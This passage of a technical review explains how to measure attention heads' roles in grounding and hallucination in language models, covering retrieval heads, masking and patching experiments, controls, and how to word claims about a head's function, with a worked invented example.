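A head's output depends on the vectors it copies as well as on the weights. For each token, the head multiplies the token's vector by its value matrix and its output matrix. With f(xᵢ) as the result for token i, the head adds up wᵢ f(xᵢ) over all tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector:

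contribution of token i = wᵢ × ‖f(xᵢ)‖

Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the full stop after "The museum opened in 1987" and 0.10 on "1987". If the copied vector has a length of 1 for the full stop and 8 for the year, multiplying attention by length gives contributions of 0.60 and 0.80, so the year adds more to the output despite receiving a sixth of the attention.

Differences of this size occur in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through it, and in the head where vector lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was only 22% of the mean, so the weights were often a fair approximation. The weights were most misleading for separator tokens and punctuation, which tended to have large weights but short vectors. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, so weights alone will tend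 to overstate how much a head takes from words like "the" compared with names.

The length of a vector says nothing about its direction, and vectors from different tokens can partly cancel when the head adds them up. The direct contribution to an output word takes direction into account:

cᵢ = wᵢ × (u · f(xᵢ))

Here u is the row of the model's output matrix for the word. If u · f(xᵢ) is 5 for the year and 0.1 for the full stop, the year raises the score of "1987" by 0.50 and the full stop raises it by 0.06. This calculation leaves out later layers, which may amplify, cancel or transform the head's output. Only an intervention includes their effect.

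### Retrieval heads

The best-known masking experiments concern heads that copy from a long text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in unrelated text and asked the model about it. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. At each step of the answer, they counted a token as copied by a head if the token that received most of the head's attention was in the hidden sentence and was also the token the model was generating. The head's score is a proportion:

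retrieval score = tokens the head copied / tokens in the hidden sentence

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token sentence scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, placing the sentence at different positions in surrounding texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They checked that the models could not answer from memory.

A head with an average score above 0.1 counted as a retrieval head. In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only about 3% to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and roughly 45% to 73% scored zero. In Yi-6B-200K, 36 retrieval heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain tokens or contexts. Further training changed the scores little. A base model's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with those of its chat or long-text version, compared with less than 0.1 between model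 families.

Wu and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring heads and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. With 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the hidden-sentence test. Masking random heads did much less damage. As the number of masked retrieval heads grew, the models first left out part of the sentence, for instance mentioning the sandwich but not the park, and later made up fluent answers, such as going to the beach.

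The effect extended to more ordinary tasks. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered questions about recent news articles, which it could not have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered its F1 score by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two cases reported, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, masking retrieval heads had little effect when the model answered directly but lowered performance considerably when it first wrote out its reasoning, presumably because it then has to attend to the question and its own earlier steps.

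These results are strong evidence that the models need retrieval heads to succeed. The evidence about failures is weaker because it comes from observing attention in failed runs. When an unmasked model made something up, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, and when it extracted the wrong passage, they were active but focused on that passage. The heads may have attended to the wrong place because earlier layers had not given them a usable representation of the question.

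### Provoking ungrounded answers

Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, masked retrieval heads to make a model hallucinate. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by Wu and colleagues' score and set the output of the top ones to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or, for IFEval, a test of following instructions such as a minimum length, the percentage of prompts followed correctly. The figures for masking randomly chosen heads are averages over several draws.

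| Test | No masking | 10 retrieval heads masked | 10 random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, with altered documents | 60.6 | 42.9 | 61.4 |
| NQ-Open, with a document | 69.7 | 64.3 | 69.5 |
| IFEval | 70.2 | 62.7 | 68.6 |
| NQ-Open, without a document | 29.0 | 28.8 | 29.3 |
| TriviaQA, without a document | 56.6 | 55.8 | 56.2 |

Performance fell most on NQ-Swap. It fell less on NQ-Open with ordinary documents, probably because the model could sometimes answer correctly from memory. Closed-book answers hardly changed. The drop on IFEval suggests that the same heads help the model follow instructions as well as retrieve facts from a document.

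Masking more retrieval heads did not steadily lower the NQ-Swap score. The score was 46.7 with 40 masked and 39.0 with 100, so the first ten accounted for most of the loss. Masking 100 random heads also lowered the score, to 54.7 on average, so part of the drop from masking 100 retrieval heads comes from general damage to the model.

DeCoRe then uses the damaged model to correct the intact one. Both predict the next token, and the method favours tokens that become less likely under masking:

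new score = (1 + α) × log p − α × log p_masked

Here p is the probability from the intact model, p_masked is that from the masked one, and α grows with the intact model's uncertainty. Suppose the intact model gives "1978" a probability of 0.50 and "1987" 0.40, while the masked model gives them 0.70 and 0.10. With α at 1, converting the new scores back from logarithms gives values proportional to p² / p_masked, or 0.36 for "1978" and 1.6 for "1987". The model now outputs "1987", the year in the document.

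On NQ-Swap, this raised the share of correct answers from 60.6% to 66.1%, a net reduction in errors of about a seventh. The method promotes a token only if masking makes it less likely relative to other candidates, so in at least some of the repaired failures the retrieval heads had probably supported the right answer, but too weakly. Context-aware decoding, which contrasts the model with a copy run without the document, reached 74.2%. The settings of the two methods differ, but the gap suggests that the document also influences the answer through other heads.

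### Heads that retrieve without copying

Wu and colleagues' score requires the attended token and the generated token to be identical, so it misses heads that attend to one word and write another. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is the name "Yuki". One puts 0.30 of its attention there but adds nothing to the score of "Yuki", while the other puts only 0.08 there and raises that score by 1.3.

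Their method, LOCOS, ranks heads by direct contribution to the answer. It adds up cᵢ over the passage that contains the answer, then subtracts what an average stretch of the same length contributes elsewhere:

LOCOS = Σ cᵢ over the passage − m / (N − m) × Σ cᵢ over all other tokens

N is the number of tokens in the text so far, and m is the number in the passage. In the paper's illustration, a 12-token passage in a text of 3,000 tokens contributes 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is 4.47. The subtraction removes heads that favour the answer wherever they attend, for example because the answer is a common word. LOCOS averages the score over steps where the model generates a correct answer token, so the ranking reflects only successful retrieval.

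The experiments tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.1 families on NoLiMa, a hidden-sentence test that requires inference from the sentence's meaning. The highest copying score of any head was 0.03 on this test, compared with 0.97 on the ordinary version. Qwen3-8B's answers had an average overlap of 0.401 with the reference answers. Masking the top 50 LOCOS heads reduced this to 0.000, while masking the top 50 heads by copying score reduced it to 0.292. Masking random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

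To test how much of this success came from measuring what heads write, Gema and colleagues replaced cᵢ in the LOCOS formula with the attention weight alone. This simpler score was worse at finding important heads in three of the six models and about as good in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, it was better when they masked 20 or 50 heads.

LOCOS picks heads because they raise the answer's score, so masking them may lower that score simply because of how they were chosen. Gema and colleagues therefore also masked the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the passage. Retrieval stayed close to normal. However, a head that reads the passage and suppresses the right answer also gets a negative score. If the group contained both kinds of head, masking them could have opposite effects that cancel out.

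The top LOCOS heads also mattered on tests that were not used to select them. Masking 50 of them lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a long story. But across the six models and two tests, masking LOCOS heads did the most damage in only six of twelve cases. On MuSiQue, masking the heads with high copying scores hurt the Gemma and OLMo models more. MuSiQue questions probably require both literal copying and inference.

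### Controls for a masking experiment

Masking any 12 heads may do some harm, so the result needs a comparison with masking other heads. Ideally these come from the same layers, because a change in an early layer affects every later layer, and a random sample from the whole model could have a different mix of depths. They should also write vectors of similar length. Otherwise the chosen heads may seem important just because they normally add more to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues partly did this in their noise test, where the control was the nearest other head in the same layer. Drawing many random sets is better than drawing one, since a single set can be unusually harmless or harmful.

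The researcher must also choose what replaces a masked head's output. DeCoRe uses zero, which removes everything the head normally writes, including any constant part that later layers may depend on. If a head writes 6 in some direction when it finds the right date and 5 on average, setting its output to zero changes it by 6, although only 1 of that reflects finding the date. Replacing the output with its average removes only that 1. The average has to be computed from other documents, because otherwise it may contain the answer.

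The LOCOS experiments instead average the head's query. The head then attends almost without regard to the current question but still copies values from the text. Because this prevents a targeted search but leaves the head active, the results aren't directly comparable with DeCoRe's.

A more precise option is to remove only what a head takes from the document. Cheng and colleagues do this for models that process images, by splitting each head's output into the sum that comes from image tokens and the sum that comes from text tokens. They then switch off one part and leave the attention weights unchanged:

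effect of the image part = score with both parts − score without the image part

The score can be the log-probability of the token the model is writing. The same split can separate a document from the rest of a prompt. It also reveals heads whose two parts have opposite effects, for instance when the image lowers a word's score and the text raises it. Cheng and colleagues estimate these effects from a single run and its gradients, which avoids a separate run for every head.

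A task that doesn't need the document helps to detect general damage. In the LOCOS study, Gema and colleagues used arithmetic, questions about which country a city belongs to, and other factual questions. They compared relative losses:

dissociation = relative loss in retrieval − relative loss on the unrelated tasks

A value of 1 means that the model has lost retrieval and no other ability. In every model, LOCOS heads reached a higher peak than heads chosen by copying score. However, sums like 47 + 23 are short and easy, so a model could do them well even if masking had damaged its handling of long prompts in general. A stricter test would put the same kind of question after a long, unrelated document.

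In the invented example, the researcher asks the model 500 questions about new documents, and 78% of the answers are grounded. Masking the 12 heads, by replacing their outputs with their averages, lowers this to 61%. The researcher also masks 20 control sets of 12 heads from the same layers, one at a time, which leaves 75% of answers grounded on average and 71% in the worst case. On closed-book questions, masking the original 12 heads lowers accuracy only from 45% to 44%, so the dissociation is 17/78 − 1/45, or about 0.20.

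About 3 of the 17 percentage points lost would therefore come from masking any 12 similar heads, and the other 14 are specific to the chosen ones. The model clearly uses these heads to ground its answers. But it still grounds 61% of its answers without them, so it must often reach the right answer another way, either through other heads or from memory.

### When other heads compensate

Masking can understate a head's importance. Suppose a head adds 4 to the score of "1987", which leads "1978" by 6. Without the head, the lead falls to 2, so the answer stays the same. Recording the scores as well as the answers shows the drop.

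Compensation is harder to detect because other parts of the model respond to the masking. If the head directly contributes 4 to the score but masking it lowers the score by only 1, later components have made up the other 3. For example, a later head may add little when the year is already in the residual stream, but retrieve it from the document when it is missing. Comparing the direct contribution with the actual drop gives a rough measure of compensation, as long as the masked head did not also influence the answer through later layers.

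Some compensation requires no backup head. Before applying the output matrix, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length. If removing a head shortens the stream by 10%, this step makes everything that remains about 1.11 times as large as it would be with the head in place, including other heads' contributions to the same answer.

Wu and colleagues found that weaker retrieval heads could partly compensate for the loss of the strongest ones. When only the strongest were masked, the models still retrieved fragments of the hidden sentence. A small effect from masking one head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant. Masking heads in groups helps because it can remove a head and its substitutes together, but it doesn't show what each head contributes. The 14 points in the invented example measure the effect of the 12 heads as a group, and may understate it if heads outside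 the group compensated.

### Patching failed answers

Masking heads worsens answers that are mostly right to begin with. Activation patching instead inserts a head's output from a successful run into a failed one to test whether that is enough to correct the failure.

Many patching experiments create the failure artificially. In the LOCOS study, Gema and colleagues removed or scrambled the relevant sentence, then patched one head at a time from a run with the intact text. They measured how much each patch raised the right answer's score relative to its strongest rival's. In Qwen3-8B, the ten heads with the largest effects were in layers 23 to 36 of 36, and most were in the last three layers. This supports the finding that the heads LOCOS selects in that model act late. But only two of the ten were also among the top ten by LOCOS score, and in Gemma-3-12B the overlap was only three.

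Gema and colleagues consider the small overlap consistent with the two scores measuring different aspects of retrieval. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also identified several heads in the first layer that patching did not. They suggest that later layers may cancel what these heads contribute, or that several heads may share a task, so that patching any one of them has little effect. This kind of patching shows which heads can restore an answer that the damaged text no longer supplies, but in a natural failure the text is intact and different components may be at fault.

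A second response sampled from the same prompt can't serve as the successful run for a natural failure. Until the two responses first differ, the model has processed the same tokens in both runs, so every head's output is the same. At the step where one response continues with "1978" and the other with "1987", only the random draw differs, so patching would change nothing.

The researcher in the invented example therefore rewords the question until the model answers from the document, which works for 100 of the 110 failures. The researcher then gives both runs the same beginning of the answer, such as "The museum opened in". At the step where the model chooses the year, the researcher copies the outputs of the 12 heads from the successful run into the failed one. The model continues from there, and the researcher checks whether the completed answer is grounded.

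Patching the 12 heads repairs 14 of the 100 failures and leaves 86 answers ungrounded. Patching 12 control heads from the same layers repairs 3.

| Test (invented example) | Before | 12 chosen heads | 12 control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking: grounded answers | 78% | 61% | 75% |
| Patching: repaired failures | 0 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

Even the 14 repairs do not prove that the heads were at fault. A patched output that contains the right year could outweigh an error that arose in a feed-forward network. To check, the researcher can patch in the opposite direction. If outputs from the failed run make the successful run fail, the heads' behaviour in the failed run was harmful in itself. The researcher can also patch only the attention weights and leave the values unchanged. If this repairs the answer, the heads had been attending to the wrong place. The researcher could then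 patch earlier layers instead. If the heads now attend to the right year without being patched themselves, the fault began in those earlier layers.

Restoring the 12 heads at that step left 86 answers wrong, so these heads explain few of the failures, even though they help grounding succeed. In those 86 cases, the model may have lost the year after the heads supplied it, given other information more weight, or needed other heads that the detector did not rank highly.

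## How far a head can be given a fixed role

Calling the 12 heads in the invented example "context heads" or "retrieval heads" would go beyond what the masking and patching tests showed. Either name implies that the heads do the same job at every token, on other tasks, and perhaps in related models.

### Retrieval from one token to the next

Wu and colleagues gave each head a single retrieval score, averaged over hundreds of tests. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, looked at each step separately. They hid a sentence containing a "magic word", a random string that no model could have memorised, in a long text and asked the model for the word. They counted a head as active at a step if, by Wu and colleagues' criterion, it was copying a token from the hidden sentence.

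In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads were active per step on average, but 238 were active at least once. The table shows how much the set of active heads changed. Overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. The fixed top 20 are the heads with the highest average scores.

| Model | Heads | Active at an average step | Active at some step | Overlap between consecutive steps | Overlap with fixed top 20 |
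|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

If two consecutive steps each have 13 active heads, an overlap of 0.28 means they share about six. More than half of the active heads therefore change from one token to the next.

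Lin and colleagues also enlarged the fixed set for Llama-3.1-8B from 20 heads to 100, and the overlap fell from 0.35 to 0.12. With 13 heads active at an average step, the overlap can't exceed 0.13 even if all 13 are among the 100, so a value of 0.12 means that about 95% of the active heads came from the top 100. The same calculation for the top 20 gives about two-thirds. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that even a broad fixed set misses most of the active heads. At least 138 other heads were active at some point, but together they account for only about 5% of activations. The results fit a fairly stable pool of heads, with different members active at each token.

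To test whether the model needs the active heads, Lin and colleagues ran it once at each step to find them, masked them, and generated the token again. Llama-3.1-8B then failed at almost every text length and position. Masking the same average number of heads from the fixed ranking caused failures at only some lengths and positions. In another test, with a 5,000-token text, they masked increasing numbers of the active heads. Other heads became active in response, including about five to seven of the fixed top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time Lin and colleagues had masked 20 heads.

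They call the active heads irreplaceable. However, the definition favors these heads in the comparison because it selects the ones that have already located the right token. Masking a fixed set removes some heads that were idle at that step and leaves some of the active ones in place. The experiment shows that the model depends on whichever heads have located the token, but it masked them as a group, so it doesn't show that any single head is irreplaceable. The scoring is also strict, since one wrong character counts as complete failure. A model that gets each of 20 tokens right with probability 0.9 gets the whole string right only 12% of the time.

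The definition counts only exact copying, so it misses the non-literal retrieval heads that LOCOS identifies. It also depends only on which token gets the most attention, so a small change in attention can alter whether a head counts as active. If a head puts 0.31 of its attention on the right token and 0.30 on the first token of the prompt, and the two weights are reversed at the next step, the head goes from active to inactive. Some of the turnover in the table may come from such small changes.

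For HotpotQA, where answers require more than copying, Lin and colleagues used a broader score. It is the share of a head's attention that falls on the supporting facts, leaving out attention sinks and the most recent tokens. As before, the active heads changed during the response, and masking them did more harm than masking a fixed set.

In one experiment, five heads determined which parts of the context the model could see. When a small network selected the heads afresh each time, Llama-3.1-8B reached an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for five fixed heads and about 0.37 for random ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better, with 0.54 against 0.50. In the other three models, the two methods were within 0.02 of each other. For this purpose, a fixed list was a reasonable approximation in most of the models.

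### Steady profiles in faithful output

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, found that attention heads behave very stably in models that process images and text. For each head and token, they measured the shares of attention that go to the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output. They define a head's faithful role as its average shares over all faithful tokens, which are those that the image supports.

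These roles were measured in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using captions for 500 photographs and 9,000 yes/no questions about them. When the faithful tokens were split at random into two halves, the roles from the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.9999. Differences between heads were 98 to 853 times larger than the uncertainty in the averages.

On hallucinated tokens, the heads departed from their roles in a similar pattern in both halves of the data, with a cosine similarity between 0.76 and 0.996. The 10% of heads that departed most in one half accounted for 21% to 33% of the squared departures in the other, compared with 10% to 12% by chance. The departures are therefore concentrated in certain heads, but the remaining 90% of heads still account for at least two-thirds of the squared departures.

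A linear classifier trained on each head's departures from its faithful average detected hallucinations with an average AUROC of 0.93 across six models and four benchmarks. Its performance depended on keeping the heads separate. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, it scored 0.926 when trained on every head's raw shares and 0.827 when those shares were averaged within each layer. Subtracting each head's faithful average from its raw shares left the score at 0.926, because a linear classifier can already make up for a constant. The results confirm that individual heads carry information about hallucination, but they would be the same if the faithful average were the wrong reference point.

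The heads' attention also didn't shift in a single direction when the model hallucinated. Wang and colleagues grouped LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucinated tokens by how the heads' attention departed from its usual pattern. One group had unusually high attention to the image, another unusually low attention to it, and a third unusually high attention to the model's own output. They did not intervene on any heads, and they state that these departures could be a cause of hallucination, a response to it, or a partial self-correction. For the yes/no questions, they fed the model both possible answers, so most of the wrong answers were not ones it would have chosen.

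### How a stable average can hide variation

The correlation of 0.9999 shows how precisely Wang and colleagues measured the averages. It doesn't show that a head behaves the same way at every token. The uncertainty in an average shrinks as the number of tokens N grows:

standard error = standard deviation / √N

Suppose a head puts 0.90 of its attention on the image at half of all tokens and 0.10 at the other half. Its average is 0.50 and its standard deviation is 0.40. Over 2,500 tokens, the standard error is only 0.008, so two samples of that size will give almost the same average, even though the head's attention to the image is never 0.50 at any token.

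The same applies to retrieval. If a head is active at 40% of steps, its measured rate will be close to 40% in two large samples, but we can't tell from that rate whether the head is active at the step where the model writes a wrong year. So a head can have a stable average, as Wang and colleagues found, and still vary from token to token, as Lin and colleagues found. The standard deviations in *Role-Break* were almost identical in both halves of the data, so how much a head varies is a stable property too and is worth reporting alongside the average.

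The variation follows a pattern. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's last-layer vector at the same step, and it reached F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.86. A head's weights don't change while the model generates text, so in that sense every head follows a fixed rule, but the rule may be too complicated for a two-word label.

Both halves of the data also came from the same task, so the correlation can't show whether a head's profile carries over to another task. The link between image attention and hallucination did not carry over, since its direction reversed between the captions and the yes/no questions.

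### Roles that persist in related models

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked whether heads keep their function when developers train a language model further, for instance to process images. They gave each model a context, a question and an answer that was either truthful or hallucinated. For every head, they trained a linear classifier to predict which kind of answer the model had been given, using the head's output at the last answer token. The classifier's accuracy on held-out examples is the head's Truth Score. It measures what information the head's output contains, regardless of where the head attends.

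A base model's head scores correlated with those of its descendants at 0.77 to 0.98 when the examples came from the same dataset. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and its LLaVA descendants fell to between 0.51 and 0.64 when the datasets differed and one of them used images. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, was only 0.04 to 0.08.

The likely explanation is that further training barely changes the heads. By the paper's measure, the attention weights of Vicuna-7B differ from those of its LLaVA descendants by about 0.03 and from those of Mistral-7B by about 1.01. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast for retrieval scores. Mistral-7B may still have similar heads despite the low correlation, because heads at the same position in unrelated models don't correspond.

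The Truth Score may partly measure answer length. In the paper's examples from HaluEval, the truthful answer is just a name, "Isla Fisher", while the hallucinated one is a full sentence. A classifier could do well by recognising long answers, and that ability would also persist in related models. Chuang and colleagues avoided HaluEval for a similar reason.

Choi and colleagues also find the truthful heads mainly in the middle and later layers. Of the 20 highest-scoring heads in LLaVA-1.5, 16 were in the last 22 of its 32 layers, but an even spread would put about 14 there.

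As a causal test, they multiplied each head's output by a factor that rises with the head's Truth Score. With the base model's scores, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. On yes/no questions about objects in photographs from one source, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 86.7% in LLaVA-1.5 and rose from 87.7% to 88.3% in LLaVA-NeXT. Random factors lowered accuracy in both models, but this control was much harsher than the method: the random factors ranged from 0 to 2, while the method's factors for LLaVA-1.5 on these questions ranged from 1 to 1.2.

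Important heads found in a base model are therefore candidates in a fine-tuned version, but the lower correlations between datasets are a reason to test them again there.

### Context heads and memory heads

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* divides the influential heads into context heads and memory heads. The experiments gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. Context heads promote "Rome", the answer in the prompt, while memory heads promote "Paris".

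To find context heads, the experiment ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with the false capital replaced by a placeholder. It then reran the original prompt with one head's output taken from the placeholder run and all the other heads held at their original outputs. The head's importance score is the resulting change in the balance between the two answers. A similar procedure finds the memory heads.

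Across eight models, switching off the heads that worked against answers from memory raised the average share of those answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off the heads that worked against answers from context raised their share from 50.3% to 88.8%. Heads identified using questions about capitals also affected answers to questions about other facts, though not always as strongly. In GPT-2 XL, switching them off raised the share of answers from memory from 59% to 98% for capitals, but only from 37% to 51% for countries.

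The paper suggests that the two kinds of head may be mutually exclusive during a conflict, but cautions that they may also have other functions. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested the division with a second kind of conflict. The short version states a false capital in a single sentence, while the paragraph version supports the false capital with invented evidence in a coherent passage.

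They switched off one head at a time in a Gemma model with 26 layers. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer in the short version. The figures are changes in probability.

| Head | Context's answer, short | Context's answer, paragraph | Remembered answer, short | Remembered answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
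| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Removing two of the four heads favoured the context's answer in the short version but the remembered answer in the paragraph version. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the context's answer would be a memory head under the earlier definition.

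Removing more heads did not always have a larger effect. In the paragraph version, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03 with no heads removed. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing any one of the ten helped. Li and colleagues attribute this to later heads receiving different input once an earlier head is gone.

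They also show mathematically how one head can do both jobs. In their simplified model, the head can attend to a token in the context with strength C₁ and copy it with strength C₃. It can also attend to the subject of the question with strength C₂ and write the remembered answer with strength C₄. The model gives the context's answer if

exp(C₁) × C₃ > exp(C₂) × C₄

and the remembered one if the right-hand side is larger. Suppose C₁ is 2, C₂ is 1, C₃ is 1 and C₄ is 2. The two sides are then 7.4 and 5.4, so the context's answer wins. If a different wording lowers C₁ to 1.5, the left side drops to 4.5 and the same head now favours memory. Li and colleagues prove that ordinary training can produce such a head, but only for a very simplified network.

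Their own method, JuICE, keeps only heads whose effect has the same direction in every kind of conflict. It runs the model once to record these heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. The table compares JuICE with the pruning method from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, using the average percentage of correct answers from memory over six sets of facts.

| Model | Conflict | Unmodified | Pruning | JuICE |
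|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | short | 11.3 | 41.1 | 75.3 |
| Gemma | paragraph | 0.2 | 42.4 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | short | 25.9 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | paragraph | 0.2 | 54.5 | 83.0 |

In Llama-2-7B, pruning worked as well as JuICE on short conflicts, the kind pruning was designed for, but much less well on paragraphs. Part of JuICE's advantage comes from its second run. JuICE's success still indicates that some heads keep the same direction across these prompts, so the earlier division holds for them. Fouilhé and colleagues warn that, because of the reversals, intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

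### Heads with several jobs

All these experiments used prompts designed to test one function, and a head may do something else on ordinary text. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few features, each active on few inputs. One feature might be active only in questions, and another when "board" is likely to come next because it followed an earlier occurrence of the current word.

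Researchers estimated how much each head contributes to each feature. They then inspected by hand the ten features most closely associated with each head, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

That percentage depends on what counts as unrelated. The autoencoders found hundreds of features that each predict a different repeated word, and a head with ten of those arguably has one job, repeating earlier patterns. The method also ignores how often a head does each job, so a head could do one job nearly all the time and still have ten different features. But ten features per head may be too few to reveal every role.

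*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) gives examples of both problems from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had identified a head that measures line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, the same head also joins the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and of years, such as "1" and "776". The vectors the head uses for these jobs form separate clusters, which supports the view that the jobs are distinct.

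Another head was known for selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice. It seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, including the name of the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general job, but they aren't fully convinced. The original label was too narrow here, whereas the line-length head's label left out unrelated jobs.

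A third head shows that a very clear test result can fail to describe ordinary behaviour. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. On ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to recognise. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, for instance, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". A researcher looking only at the tokens would have dismissed this attention as noise, but an earlier head had moved information about Zambia to "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

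A fixed label can still be justified. *Copy Suppression* describes a head in GPT-2 small that has one main role across all the kinds of text the model was trained on. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. This mechanism, which the paper derives from the head's weights, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It also explains why earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that systematically favoured the wrong answer.

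This head could mislead measurements of grounding, because its strong attention to a word in the context makes the model less likely to repeat that word. Such suppression is one possible reason for a detector to give a head a negative coefficient.

### Wording a claim about a head

*Copy Suppression* sets a high standard for assigning a head a fixed role. It gives evidence from a broad range of text, describes a mechanism, and measures how much of the head's effect that mechanism explains. Most studies of grounding test a head on one or two tasks, which supports only a claim about the head's role in those tasks.

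A claim about a head's role needs to name the model, because head numbers don't correspond across unrelated models. It also needs to name the task and, for conflicts between context and memory, the kind of conflict, since two of the four Gemma heads reversed their role between sentence and paragraph conflicts. Adding "in this test" helps keep readers from taking a result as a permanent property of the head.

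A claim about a head's role should specify the statistic behind it, because a head can attend to a document, copy tokens from it, or produce outputs that distinguish truthful answers from hallucinated ones, and these properties don't always occur together. For retrieval, reporting that a head is "active at 40% of steps" is more informative than calling it a "retrieval head". A claim about a head's effect on the model should also state what the researcher changed, what replaced the head's normal output, and how much making the same change to comparable heads mattered.

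The ranking of heads needs its own check. A researcher can repeat the selection with another random seed, another sample of documents and another dataset, and report how many of the same heads are selected again. In van Dijk's experiments, no head was selected on all four datasets.

Assigning a fixed role to a group of heads is usually safer than assigning one to a single head, because other heads can compensate when one is removed. The group's effect has to be measured directly, since Li and colleagues found that removing ten helpful heads worked less well than removing three.

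In the invented example, an overstated conclusion would be:

> Llama-2-7B-chat has 12 context heads that ground its answers in the document, and it hallucinates when they fail.

The number 12 depends on the sample size and the correction for multiple tests. The model still grounded most of its answers without these heads, and restoring their outputs repaired few of the failures. Suppose the researcher has also repeated the selection on ten random samples of the documents and on a set of news summaries. A version that the evidence supports would be:

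In Llama-2-7B-chat, a group of 12 heads attended less to the document in ungrounded spans than in matched grounded ones. In a test with 500 questions about new documents, replacing the group's outputs with their averages lowered the share of grounded answers from 78% to 61%, while doing the same to similar heads in the same layers lowered it to 75%. Inserting the group's outputs from successful runs repaired 14 of 100 failures, while inserting those of similar heads repaired 3. Nine of the 12 heads were selected again in at least eight of ten random samples, but only four were selected on news summaries.

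"The 12 selected heads" is enough as a short name for the group. Calling them "context heads" would require similar results on summaries and on other kinds of conflict.
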